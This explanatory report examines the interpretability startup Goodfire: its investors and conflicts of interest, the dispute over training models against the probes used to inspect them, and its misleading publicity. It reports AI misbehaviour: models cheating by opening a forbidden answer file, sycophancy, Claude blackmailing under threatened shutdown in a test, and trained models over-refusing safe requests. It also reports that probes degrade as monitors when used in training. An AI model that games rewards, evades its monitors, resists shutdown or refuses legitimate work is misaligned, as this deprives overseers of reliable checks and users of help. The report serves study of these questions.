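Anthropic joined Goodfire's funding round in April 2025. In Goodfire's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making AI models understandable. Goodfire didn't announce how much Anthropic invested. IT之家, citing The Information, reported that it was $1 million and that this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another startup.

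A $1 million investment by Anthropic would be 2% of Goodfire's $50 million round. The company was worth more than the round, so Anthropic's money must have bought less than 2% of Goodfire, which is far too little to control it. Anthropic may have invested again in the February 2026 round. It isn't on SVDaily's list of investors in that round, but the list ends with "and others".

Goodfire's larger investors may have more effect on what it reports. Lightspeed and Menlo Ventures, which led its first two rounds, have also invested heavily in Anthropic. Lightspeed led Anthropic's $3.5 billion funding round in March 2025. If Goodfire published something that seriously damaged Anthropic, these investors could lose far more on their Anthropic shares than they have put into Goodfire. There is no public sign that either firm has tried to influence a study.

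In November 2026, The Information reported that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. According to unnamed people familiar with the talks, a senior OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial deal. That price was over four times Goodfire's February valuation. The companies did not agree on a purchase.

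Some parts of this account are firmer than others:

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Anthropic invested in 2025 | Goodfire's own announcement |
| Anthropic invested $1 million | The Information's reporting |
| Altman and other OpenAI leaders held talks with Goodfire | The Information's reporting |
| An OpenAI executive proposed a price above $5 billion | Unnamed sources, according to The Information |
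| Goodfire's managers thought independence might be worth more | The Information's reporting |
| OpenAI agreed to an embedded assessment by Goodfire | Announcements by both companies |

The Information's headline says that OpenAI "explored" an acquisition, which could mean anything from a conversation to a detailed offer. Its newsletter on the talks, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, says they concerned "a possible acquisition or partnership" and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The talks would matter even if the price is wrong, because OpenAI later gave Goodfire access to its models as an assessor. The reports on that agreement don't say whether OpenAI is paying Goodfire, or how much.

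Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. thezvi told readers to draw their own conclusions about the company's motives. Goodfire is just as independent if it turned down a buyer for commercial reasons, but those reasons could lead it to accept a better offer later. The possibility of a sale to OpenAI gives Goodfire some reason to stay on good terms with it.

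### Does selling to rivals keep a company honest?

Goodfire has a commercial reason to be fair to all its customers. If Anthropic or Google thought Goodfire had covered up a problem for OpenAI, they would have less reason to trust its tools or give its staff access to their models. A startup owned by OpenAI would already have lost most of its business from those two companies.

How strong this reason is depends on whether anyone would find out. Suppose that publishing an embarrassing result would cost Goodfire a $5 million contract, and that other customers would withdraw $50 million of business if they learned it had buried the result. Looking only at the money, Goodfire would do better to bury it if

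5 > *q* × 50

where *q* is the chance of discovery, so burying the result pays if that chance is below 10%. Discovery is fairly likely with an open model and unlikely with an unfinished OpenAI model, so Goodfire's reputation is a weaker safeguard for its work inside OpenAI.

Competition among their customers didn't keep credit rating agencies honest before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that paid for the ratings were rivals, but they all wanted high ratings for the mortgage securities they sold. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. AI developers also compete with one another, and none of them wants it reported that its model deceives people.

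The comparison is limited because the banks bought ratings to show to other people. The main audience for Goodfire's assessment is OpenAI's researchers, who want to fix their models and would be hindered by a false assurance that nothing is wrong. Goodfire therefore has good reason to tell OpenAI the truth in private. OpenAI has less reason to want the same findings published, especially now. ITPro reported that California had sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A published account of another failure could become evidence in court.

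According to thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argued that the terms of the embedded assessments would make it easy for the company to hide things. They have inside knowledge of OpenAI, but they are also in a dispute with it, so they too have an interest to disclose.

Working for rival developers can lead a company to publish less. Reuters reported in October 2026 that developers worry evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to competitors. OpenAI has more reason to worry about Goodfire than about most assessors, because Anthropic owns part of Goodfire. Goodfire can reassure OpenAI by keeping its staff on separate projects, or by saying very little in public about what they saw.

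Goodfire's publications so far don't settle which incentive is stronger. Its study of reward hacking reported very high rates of misbehaviour in named models, which might suggest that it is willing to embarrass developers. But there is no public sign that those developers were customers, and the models were open, so Goodfire may have chosen them only because it could study them without anyone's permission.

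In its work for Prima Mente, Goodfire described the model's reliance on the length of DNA fragments as a new class of biomarkers, though a critic might have called it a shortcut. Goodfire's description may prove correct, but it was also the one that benefited both companies most. Their interests could affect how readers understood the result even if no one invented or hid anything.

Better evidence may come from Goodfire's work at OpenAI. If Goodfire publishes a serious fault that OpenAI would have preferred to keep private, Goodfire's claim to independence will be much stronger. Reports of success alone would be harder to interpret, because OpenAI might have blocked publication of the failures or Goodfire might have found few. Readers could tell the difference more easily if Goodfire published its research questions before it had the answers, as medical researchers do when they register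 a trial.

### How much a financial tie proves

Some people in AI safety object to this sort of scrutiny. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a LessWrong post, described Goodfire as a startup that uses interpretability for "capabilities", meaning to make AI models more powerful, and criticised the way people move between evaluators and AI companies. A commenter disputed the criticism of these job changes and called the description of Goodfire unfair. The commenter acknowledged that Goodfire did some capabilities work, and wished it did less, but said the description would mislead readers who knew nothing else about the company.

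Ties between funders, researchers and companies are easy to find in a field this small. Apollo Research wrote the survey of open problems on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that Eric Schmidt co-founded. A year later Schmidt invested in Goodfire, where Sharkey, the survey's lead author, was by then working. But in the survey, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that the field had produced few tools that made the most advanced AI systems safer in practice, and they criticised companies for publishing selectively.

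Anthropic's investment didn't stop Goodfire's researchers from disagreeing with Anthropic either. Cammarata's essay disputed superposition, a hypothesis that Anthropic's researchers had done much to popularise. It appeared in October 2026, within months of the talks with OpenAI, when Goodfire had a reason to look as impressive as possible. Neither the investment nor the timing is evidence of whether he is right about neurons, which researchers can find out by examining them.

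Financial ties help readers judge a finding when no one can check it directly. Suppose that half of all new methods work, and that independent teams report success for 90% of the methods that work and 20% of those that don't. A report of success from an independent team then raises the chance that a method works from 50% to 82%. If a company also reports success for 90% of the methods that work, but for 50% of those that don't, its report raises the chance only to 64%. These rates are invented, but they show why a reader can treat a company's report as evidence and still give it less weight than an independent one. Once another team has repeated the work, the company's financial interest matters much less.

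Readers can make that adjustment only if they know about the tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that independent researchers replace the usual statement of "no competing interests" with one that specifically rules out funding, collaboration and employment. Interpretability startups could be just as specific by stating in each study whether the model's owner is a customer or shareholder, whether it has discussed buying the startup, and whether it could ask for changes before publication.

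## Should models be trained on the signals used to inspect them?

Many AI safety researchers want developers to use interpretability tools only to check models, not to train them. Goodfire, the only startup in this dispute, plans to sell training that uses those tools. In its experiments on small models, training with probes reduced false statements and cheating, and a probe could usually still detect the behaviour afterwards. These results justify continuing the research, but not using the method on frontier models yet. Two of Goodfire's founders said much the same in March 2026.

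### A norm older than Goodfire

The norm exists because once a developer trains a model to do well on an inspection tool, a good result from that tool is weaker evidence that the model is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, gave a version of this warning in 2022, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. In 2025, thezvi nicknamed such training "The Most Forbidden Technique".

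Some plans for making advanced AI safe depend on keeping inspection tools out of training. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei discussed using interpretability as a test set. Developers normally hold back a test set of examples from training to see how the model performs on new material, and here they would hold back the inspection tools in the same way.

### Choosing what a model learns

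McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, explained the company's alternative in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published on 5 February 2026, the day the company announced its third funding round. Developers now train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or rewards, and train again. With intentional design, McGrath wants them to see what a model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts to keep.

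His example is a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic but also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time. At each training step, the computer calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change the model so that it predicts the text better. Goodfire compares the gradient with each feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to estimate how much the step would affect that feature.

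In the three-neuron network described earlier, suppose the gradient on a text about a cat calls for changing the activity by (0.2, 0.2, 0). Multiplying this by the cat pattern (1, 1, 0), number by number, and adding the results gives 0.4. The same calculation for the chair pattern (1, 0, 1) gives 0.2, because both patterns include the first neuron. But Goodfire also multiplies each result by the feature's activity. The chair feature is inactive in this text, so its score is zero. The training step therefore mostly teaches the model about cats.

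A language model could then read the labels on the affected features and follow written instructions to decide which changes to accept. It might keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate talk. McGrath wrote that simply deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails but that other algorithms work. He listed methods by other researchers that had inspired Goodfire, but he didn't describe the company's own methods in enough detail for anyone to test them.

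### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Goodfire's first detailed example used a simpler method. Goodfire published it on 11 February. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. Instead of choosing among parts of a gradient, they used probes to supply rewards in reinforcement learning:

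1. Gemma answers questions on biology, law, history and other subjects.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, picks out the factual claims in the answers and checks them with a web search.
3. The researchers use Gemini's results to train two probes on Gemma's internal activity. One finds factual claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
4. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes the retraction or correction.
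5. Another probe estimates whether that response has dealt with the error. There is one such probe for retractions and one for corrections. During training, both read a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which training can't change.
6. The reward is the probe's estimate multiplied by scores for clarity and for staying on topic. Training makes responses with high rewards more likely.

Prasad and colleagues estimate that paying Gemini to judge the responses during the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000. Using probes instead cost about $3,800.

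The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but much of that did not come from changing the model:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer made the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections dealt with flagged claims | 13 |

Anyone who ran the trained model without the probes would get only the first 10 points of the reduction. The original Gemma, with the same monitoring and its corrections inserted as it wrote, already achieved a reduction of about 31%, so more than half of the improvement didn't require training on probes. The full 58% also depended on generating 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and using the best. In its funding announcement, Goodfire credited the reduction to "interpretability-informed training", which explains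 only part of it.

The trained model made fewer errors while making about as many factual claims per answer, an average of 63.4 compared with 63.6 before training. Its results on standard tests were mostly unchanged, though its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the frozen copy.

Gemini labelled the training data and graded the final results, so any consistent mistakes it makes could affect both. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, but an evaluation by independent fact-checkers would be more convincing.

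### The debate in February 2026

The criticism began before the hallucination paper came out. On 6 February, Benson (2026) asked in the LessWrong post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* whether Goodfire was properly managing the risks of the forbidden technique. One reply objected that the technique "trains away your ability to interpret".

A comment under *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* suggested that choosing among parts of a gradient might differ from penalising a model for what a detector finds, though the commenter didn't know whether the difference mattered. But Goodfire's first published evidence came from a system that used probes as rewards, which is much closer to what the critics had in mind.

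McGrath had tried to answer this objection in Goodfire's original essay. He agreed that crude ways of training on a probe can ruin it, but wrote that the frozen copy had prevented this through billions of tokens of training. He also suggested using different tools for training and testing. Training tools run constantly, so they need to take little compute, as SAEs do. A final test happens only once, so it could use slower tools, such as AI agents that investigate the model at length.

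McGrath called this division hypothetical and said it would need extensive testing before anyone used it near a frontier model. He also acknowledged that interpretability tools may rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts. If so, a second tool would be less independent than it looks. In a March interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he and Balsam agreed that the techniques were immature and probably unsuitable for frontier models at that point.

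*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) separates research on the method from its use by frontier developers. Someone who opposes even the research has to believe that using the method would probably harm safety and that the research makes its use sufficiently likely. The post argues that frontier developers are unlikely to adopt the method soon because they would have to change highly optimised training software, which they would do only for major gains.

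The effort of changing the software discourages developers from training on inspection signals, which is somewhat reassuring while the gains are small. But Goodfire is trying to make the gains large, and if it succeeds, that effort will deter developers much less. Researchers would then need evidence that the inspection tools still work, which they can only get by running experiments before developers want to use the method.

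Byrnes conditionally defends some training on these signals, using human compassion as an example. Learning that a faraway friend is suffering can be painful even if we see nothing of it, so the brain's reward system must respond to what we believe as well as what we see. Compassion generally lasts into old age, even though the reward system has been acting on it for decades. Byrnes concludes that some ways of connecting internal signals to rewards could be safe and useful while others would make AI more dangerous, and he wants a theory that can tell them apart.

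Byrnes took no position on Goodfire and expected the theory to look quite different from the company's work. A reply to *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* questioned the comparison with the brain. For many purposes, people need an accurate sense of what others feel, and this need may be what keeps compassion working. Researchers haven't tried very hard to make a model's readability useful to the model in the same way. Byrnes's argument supports looking for a safe design, but it doesn't show that Goodfire has found one.

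### The experiment on cheating

Goodfire released a much larger study on 5 November 2026, after giving TIME exclusive access to it. Booth quoted Naomi Saphra, of Boston University, as saying that "this could be a breakthrough" and that its practical value would depend partly on how much human effort it required. Saphra doesn't work for Goodfire, but the article didn't mention that the paper thanks her for reading the manuscript. Other specialists had to wait for publication to judge the results from the full paper, which links to a code repository.

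In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, arithmetic puzzles in which it had to combine some numbers to reach a target. The instructions gave a range that contained the target and told the model not to open a separate file that contained the target itself.

A model that solved the puzzle on attempt *n* received a reward of

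0.8 + 0.2/*n*

which is 1 for a correct first attempt and 0.9 for a correct second one. Failure earned nothing. The ordinary reward didn't depend on whether the model had opened the file, so cheating paid.

The researchers ran each puzzle 32 times and used a probe to give every run a score for cheating. They then adjusted the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × (probe score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

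The penalty strength λ was at most 0.4. At that strength, a run that solved the puzzle on the first attempt by opening the file, with a probe score one standard deviation above average, would have its reward cut from 1 to 0.6. An honest run that needed two attempts and had an average probe score would keep its reward of 0.9.

With the ordinary reward, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of runs to opening it in all of them within ten updates. When a penalty based on the probe was added, cheating almost disappeared and the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. A penalty based on a random pattern of activity made no difference, so the effect came from the probe's specific pattern rather than from having a penalty at all.

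Fel and colleagues also tried discarding every run in which the model had opened the file and training only on the rest, which worked in one of three attempts. Another useful baseline would be a fixed penalty for opening the file. If that worked as well as the probe, this experiment wouldn't need one, although a probe might still help with cheating that no simple rule can catch.

"Honestly" also has a narrow meaning here. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model could score well by noticing the pattern instead of getting better at arithmetic. This was allowed, but the high score is not evidence of better mathematical ability.

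What the model learned carried over to chess puzzles it had not trained on, which also came with a forbidden file containing the answer. Before any of this training, the model opened the file 30% of the time and solved 26% of the puzzles honestly. After ordinary training on arithmetic, it opened the file 99% of the time. After training with a probe, it opened the file at most 0.4% of the time and solved between 48% and 71% of the puzzles honestly. This is encouraging, but both tasks offered the same way to cheat, and a coding agent has many others.

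### Flattery, harmful answers and X-rays

The same paper reports a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily. The researchers asked language models factual questions, told them their answers were wrong, and counted how often they gave in. Fewer than 1% of the training examples looked sycophantic, so removing suspicious examples helped little. Penalising a model when its internal pattern for sycophancy influenced its preferences worked much better in models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. It also kept the improvements from ordinary training.

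The results for harmful answers were more mixed. Training with a reward from a frozen copy reduced the harmfulness score of two small models from about 0.7 to 0.01. But in a test of excessive caution, the trained models refused between 14% and 20% of safe requests, compared with about 2% for the original models. After much longer training, some answers turned into lengthy moralising or repeated refusals, which scored low on the harmfulness probe but would be useless to a customer.

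Fel and colleagues also worked on chest X-rays. In their training data, every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain, a tube used to treat it, so a model could learn to look for the tube instead of the illness. Claude Opus 5.5 picked out suspicious features for the researchers to penalise. Accuracy on the hardest group of patients rose from 33% to at least 56% in the best versions. Each group in the test had only 25 patients, so the gain was about six people, and a hospital would need a much larger trial.

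Booth's figure of 1/300th gives an idea of the remaining gap in size, since a system 300 times as large as the 9-billion-parameter model would have 2.7 trillion parameters. Thomas Fel, one of the researchers, expects larger models to represent concepts more clearly, which would make the probes more effective. He may be right, but the paper leaves open whether the probes would keep working throughout a frontier training run. Even in small models, results can get worse with longer training, as the harmful-answer experiment shows.

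### Did the probes still work?

Training can use a probe in two ways. It can subtract the probe's score from a reward, as in the arithmetic example, or it can adjust the model's parameters directly to lower the score. The direct method did far more damage to the original probes. The table shows some of the results, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Behaviour and method | Original probe before training | Original probe after training | New probe after training |
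|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, score subtracted from reward | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Cheating, direct adjustment | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Sycophancy, penalty on its influence | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Harmful answers, direct adjustment | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

When the score for harmful answers served only as a reward, the original probe stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. So the critics were right that training on a probe can ruin it, and Goodfire was right that the training method matters a great deal. Even with the safer method, the probe in the cheating experiment fell from 0.98 to 0.88. Its average error rate therefore rose from 2% to 12%, which would be serious for a monitor in daily use.

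In most of these cases, building a new probe solved the problem. But a new probe requires correctly labelled examples. Fel and colleagues could label theirs by checking whether a model had opened the file. They also tested the cheating probes by feeding the trained model runs that the original model had produced. This shows that the trained model still distinguishes those examples internally, but it is weaker evidence about a new kind of misbehaviour that appears only after training.

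A developer looking for hidden deception may have no file to check and no reliable labels. The norm matters most here, because the inspection tool may provide the only evidence. Hallucinations and forbidden files are good places to begin research because other evidence exists, but success there doesn't show what would happen without that evidence.

### Did commerce cause the dispute?

Researchers without a product to sell have also used internal signals in training. In 2025, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a nonprofit, trained models with a lie detector and found that the results depended partly on the detector's accuracy. Also that year, researchers working with Anthropic published positive preventative steering, which strengthens an unwanted trait inside a model during training to reduce the pressure on the model to learn it. It was one of the methods that inspired McGrath, and it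 worked moderately well in Goodfire's sycophancy test.

OpenAI researchers also warned in 2025 against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning, which developers use to monitor the model. The debate over training on inspection signals would therefore exist without Goodfire.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) includes a medical chat test in which patients' questions suggest a diagnosis. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's answer and half a point for flattery, meaning a wrong answer that agrees with the patient. The study compares this with training in which flattery earns nothing, and repeats the training ten times. Goodfire's main cheating results average three runs, and its harmful-answer results come from one run for each setting. More runs would make it easier to tell whether a method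 works reliably or succeeded by chance.

Goodfire's commercial plans make the question more important. In its funding announcement, Goodfire listed "interpretable training pipelines" among the uses of its platform and invited a few "design partners" to work with it. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that intentional design was one of three purposes of interpretability, along with scientific discovery and monitoring. Goodfire could therefore drop intentional design and still have a business, but it has promised investors and customers that the idea will be important.

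A comment under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* suggests that such a product would be easiest to sell to companies that use open models or train their own. These customers would get better behaviour immediately, while a loss of reliable monitoring might show up only later and affect other people. But Goodfire also sells probes as monitors, which gives it a reason to keep them working.

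Money probably also influenced the timing. Goodfire presented its broad vision with its funding news, six days before it published the hallucination paper, so critics had to respond to the vision before they could examine an experiment. In the interview, Balsam said that Goodfire would share more of its methods as it grew more confident in them. That is a normal way to run a research programme, but outsiders may not hear about the versions that damaged the probes unless the company publishes those too.

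### Keeping some probes out of training

One safeguard would be to build two probes for the same behaviour, from different examples, and use only one in training. If the probe used in training shows a large improvement and the other doesn't, the developer should distrust the improvement. The test is stronger if the people running the training never see the other probe's results.

One version of the cheating experiment came close to this. The reward came from a different model, Qwen3.6-35B, so the original probe on the smaller model played no part in the training. The probe's accuracy still fell to about the same level as when the smaller model supplied its own score. Some of the fall may therefore come from ordinary changes during training, which a developer would have to allow for when comparing two probes.

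Keeping inspection strictly separate from training is harder in practice than the norm implies. By public accounts, Goodfire's monitoring of OpenAI's training runs, announced eleven days after the cheating paper, is meant to find faults, not to supply rewards. But if engineers keep changing the training until a probe stops raising alarms, they are also selecting for a model that doesn't set off the probe. Fel and colleagues mention a similar indirect pressure when developers adjust rewards after noticing cheating. OpenAI could limit the problem by withholding at least one probe from those engineers and running it only on the finished model.

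## Do their public claims mislead non-specialists?

Some of Goodfire's publicity would mislead anyone who took it literally, although its founders are usually more careful when they speak at length. Goodfire is the only one of the startups that has drawn enough publicity to compare with its technical work. The clearest falsehood came from an investor, Andreessen Horowitz, before Goodfire existed. Nobody appears to have measured how any of these claims affected public beliefs.

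### "Brain surgery" and "internal thoughts"

In its August 2024 seed announcement, Goodfire compared its controls to "brain surgery" on a model. A surgeon removes the tissue that causes a problem and tries to leave the rest of the brain working, so the equivalent for a model would be to permanently change the parameters behind one behaviour without affecting any other. The chat program Goodfire released a month later only steered the model, without changing its parameters. Some controls did almost nothing, and any effect ended when the user reset the control.

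In 2025 Ho, the chief executive, told Sequoia Capital that the company hadn't "quite cracked" making precise edits that produce a usable new model without unintended side effects.

Goodfire also called its product the first to apply interpretability research to the practical understanding and editing of models. Three months earlier, Anthropic had let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in almost every answer because researchers had turned up a feature for the bridge. Potts gives an example from 2013, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a method for examining image models to find a better model. Goodfire's claim is defensible if "product" means something sold to developers, but few readers would notice that it depends on this meaning.

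In the same announcement, Goodfire exaggerated the problem it wanted to solve. It cited a McKinsey survey for the claim that 44% of business leaders had suffered a negative consequence of "unintended model behavior". But McKinsey had asked about negative consequences of using generative AI in general, including cybersecurity and intellectual property problems. Just under a quarter of respondents reported harm from inaccuracy, which is closer to what Goodfire described.

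In April 2025, Goodfire announced that Ember gave "direct, programmable access" to a model's "internal thoughts". SVDaily reproduced the sentence without comment. Taken literally, it means that a customer could read and rewrite what a model was thinking. Ember's customers instead saw a list of active features, with labels that a language model had written. A feature labelled "fraud" could be active because the model was planning a fraud or because it was summarising a newspaper article about one.

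Goodfire described its Ember platform as "universal" and "model-agnostic." The method may work on many kinds of model, but it requires access to their internals, so a customer could not use Ember on ChatGPT.

Elsewhere in the announcement, Goodfire wrote that even leading researchers have little idea how neural networks function. This describes the field much better, but alongside the promise of access to a model's thoughts, it could give readers the impression that only Goodfire's customers understand these systems.

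### A forecast for 2028

At the end of the Sequoia interview, host Sonya Huang asked Ho whether, and when, researchers would confidently understand a neural network. He replied that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out". Huang joked that this would be just in time for his next round of funding.

Ho gave listeners reasons to discount the forecast. He made it in a round of quick predictions, which he began by imagining himself in 2035 looking back on how wrong he had been. He also called the existing maps of models partial, said the technique had "all sorts of flaws", and suggested that researchers might need a new idea of a model's basic units of computation. But Huang's introduction, the part most people who click on an episode will hear, included the forecast but none of his doubts. She also told listeners that Goodfire could steer models with "increasingly surgical precision".

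Ho was more careful in writing. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay from the same year, he presented surgical edits as a goal and warned that "success is not guaranteed". He also wrote that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will eventually be able to explain. Nanda already expected less from interpretability. Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summarised his change of mind as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Ho's forecast could still come true, but a listener who took it for the field's consensus would be wrong.

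The essay's examples of AI going wrong are less careful than its claims about interpretability. Ho wrote that Claude had learned to "scheme and blackmail when threatened with shutdown", without mentioning that Anthropic saw this in a fictional test scenario. His opening example was a 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's testers had felt something was off before the release, and Ho suggested better interpretability tools might have helped them find the cause.

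That is plausible, but Ho's essay leaves out how the episode ended. Potts points out that people noticed the flattery from the model's behaviour, and that OpenAI fixed it by improving the training and the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives). As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model. Ordinary methods failed before the release but worked after it, and a reader of the essay could easily conclude that they had failed completely.

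### The claim that the problem was solved

Andreessen Horowitz made its claim, which Sharkey and colleagues called false, to the US President in 2023 and later to the UK Parliament. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes the passage. The firm was answering advocates of AI safety guidelines, who had pointed out that models are black boxes. It said that "recent advancements" had "resolved this issue" and so ensured the integrity of open-source models, but it didn't identify the advances. The best-known result that autumn was Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, which studied only a tiny model.

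Nanda replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it wasn't "within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, made the same claim at a US Senate forum and later conceded under questioning that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who signed the statement along with Yann LeCun, Tyler Cowen and others, said he hadn't proofread it. He called the claim "clearly incorrect" and said he didn't care much about the issue.

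This account comes from the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superhuman AI and have a strong motive to publicise an opponent's mistake. But the critics included people who work on interpretability at frontier developers, and two people on the firm's side admitted the error. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by the firm or the other signatories to correct the record with either government.

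UK lawmakers don't seem to have believed the claim. *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024), by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, still described the way a model reaches an answer as a "black box". It listed the difficulty of interpreting that process among the reasons it was unclear how quickly language models should enter high-stakes uses. The report cited Andreessen Horowitz's evidence, but on market competition.

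The committee heard 41 expert witnesses, reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence and had an Oxford professor of computer science as its adviser. Someone who read the same claim in a newsletter would probably have had nothing to check it against.

The claim came from an investor, so it is not evidence that interpretability startups mislead lawmakers. Some AI safety researchers partly blamed Anthropic for presenting its results too triumphantly. Others replied that Anthropic had always been clear that the problem was unsolved. That seems fairer, because the claim went far beyond anything Anthropic had published.

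Goodfire's investors have been only slightly more restrained. In the April 2025 announcement, Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures at least described work in progress, saying the company was "cracking open that box" so that businesses could "truly understand, guide, and control" their AI systems.

### Developers and journalists do it too

Others described models in terms of brains and thoughts before Goodfire did. Anthropic called its public account of the 2025 research on Claude 3.5 Haiku "Tracing the thoughts of a large language model", a month before Goodfire offered access to "internal thoughts". IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* told readers that researchers were watching Claude's processes "unfold in real time", although Anthropic had written that its researchers needed a few hours to understand the steps behind a prompt of only tens of words.

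Journalists used similar comparisons for Anthropic's earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet. In TIME, *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work* (Perrigo, 2024) described the technique as "essentially scanning the 'brain'" of a model. A month later, the ArnoldIT blog post *Can Anthropic Break Into the AI Black Box?* (2024) quoted the passage, suggested that Anthropic "may have found the solution" and said the method would be perfect for congressional hearings if it panned out. The New York Times report on the same research, republished in The Star as *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious* (2024), had a headline that fits the evidence much better.

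Roelof Botha of Sequoia also thought of using these tools in testimony, and asked Ho how long it would be before a court called him to explain why a model had done something. Ho guessed a few years. A judge would need to know what caused a particular answer, and a list of the features active at the time would not establish that.

Some critics think the phrase "black box" is misleading. In June 2025, Tech Policy Press published an argument that the industry pretends to know less than it does. Developers know how they train language models, and they know that a model responds to text by producing more text of a similar kind. A news report of a chatbot behaving unethically in a test is less mysterious once readers know that the test gave the chatbot the beginning of a story about unethical behaviour. Researchers still can't explain how the connected neurons produce a particular output. When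 Amodei wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", he was accurate about the neurons, but a newspaper reader might think he meant that developers understand nothing about how their models work.

An interpretability company gains from both exaggerations, since a deeper mystery makes the tool that solves it more valuable. In an interview with Lawfare, Josh Batson of Anthropic gave the better comparison of a trained horse, which is also something of a black box. If it stops, its rider may not know why and can't find out by asking. People still ride horses successfully, so the comparison conveys that some things are unknown without suggesting that everything is.

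### From press release to news story

The best evidence on how exaggeration spreads comes from health research. In a 2014 study in the *BMJ*, Petroc Sumner and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011, the papers behind them, and 668 news stories about the same research. They checked the press releases and news stories for advice stronger than the paper's, claims of cause and effect where the paper had found only a correlation, and conclusions about humans drawn from research on animals.

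| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, after an exaggerated release | News stories that had it, after an accurate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

In this study, most of the exaggeration in science news was already in the press releases, though many people blame journalists for it. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration. Some findings may be tempting to exaggerate, whoever writes about them.

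Sumner and colleagues found little sign that exaggeration increased a story's coverage. Some of the same researchers then ran a randomised trial, published in 2019, with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. They edited some releases to make the claims match the evidence or to add an explicit warning that correlation need not mean causation. These releases got about as much coverage as the others, and some of the warnings appeared in the news stories.

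A university press office mainly wants coverage, while a startup's funding announcement must also impress investors, customers and potential recruits. Goodfire might therefore lose more by being modest. It also faces less scrutiny than the universities Sumner studied when a trade site reprints its announcement, as SVDaily did, because no reporter reviews the company's wording before it reaches readers. A reporter who mentions a limitation, as Booth did about model size in TIME, can make the coverage less misleading.

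### Does talk of brains make people more trusting?

In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether neuroscience makes explanations more convincing. They described psychological findings to people, such as that those who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. Each finding came with a good explanation or a circular one, and half the explanations mentioned brain scans that added nothing to the logic. Readers rated the explanations from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3 (very satisfying).

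The 81 readers with no training in neuroscience rated the circular explanations −0.73 on average without the irrelevant brain-scan information and +0.16 with it. They rated good explanations about 0.9 either way, so the information mostly raised ratings of bad explanations. It also swayed students taking a neuroscience course, but not experts, who rated good explanations lower when they included it.

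In later research by Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor, people also preferred explanations in sciences other than neuroscience when they included irrelevant details from a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology. Interpretability offers this sort of detail. "The chatbot was rude because its rudeness feature was active" sounds better than "the chatbot was rude because it tends to be rude", though it may not explain much more.

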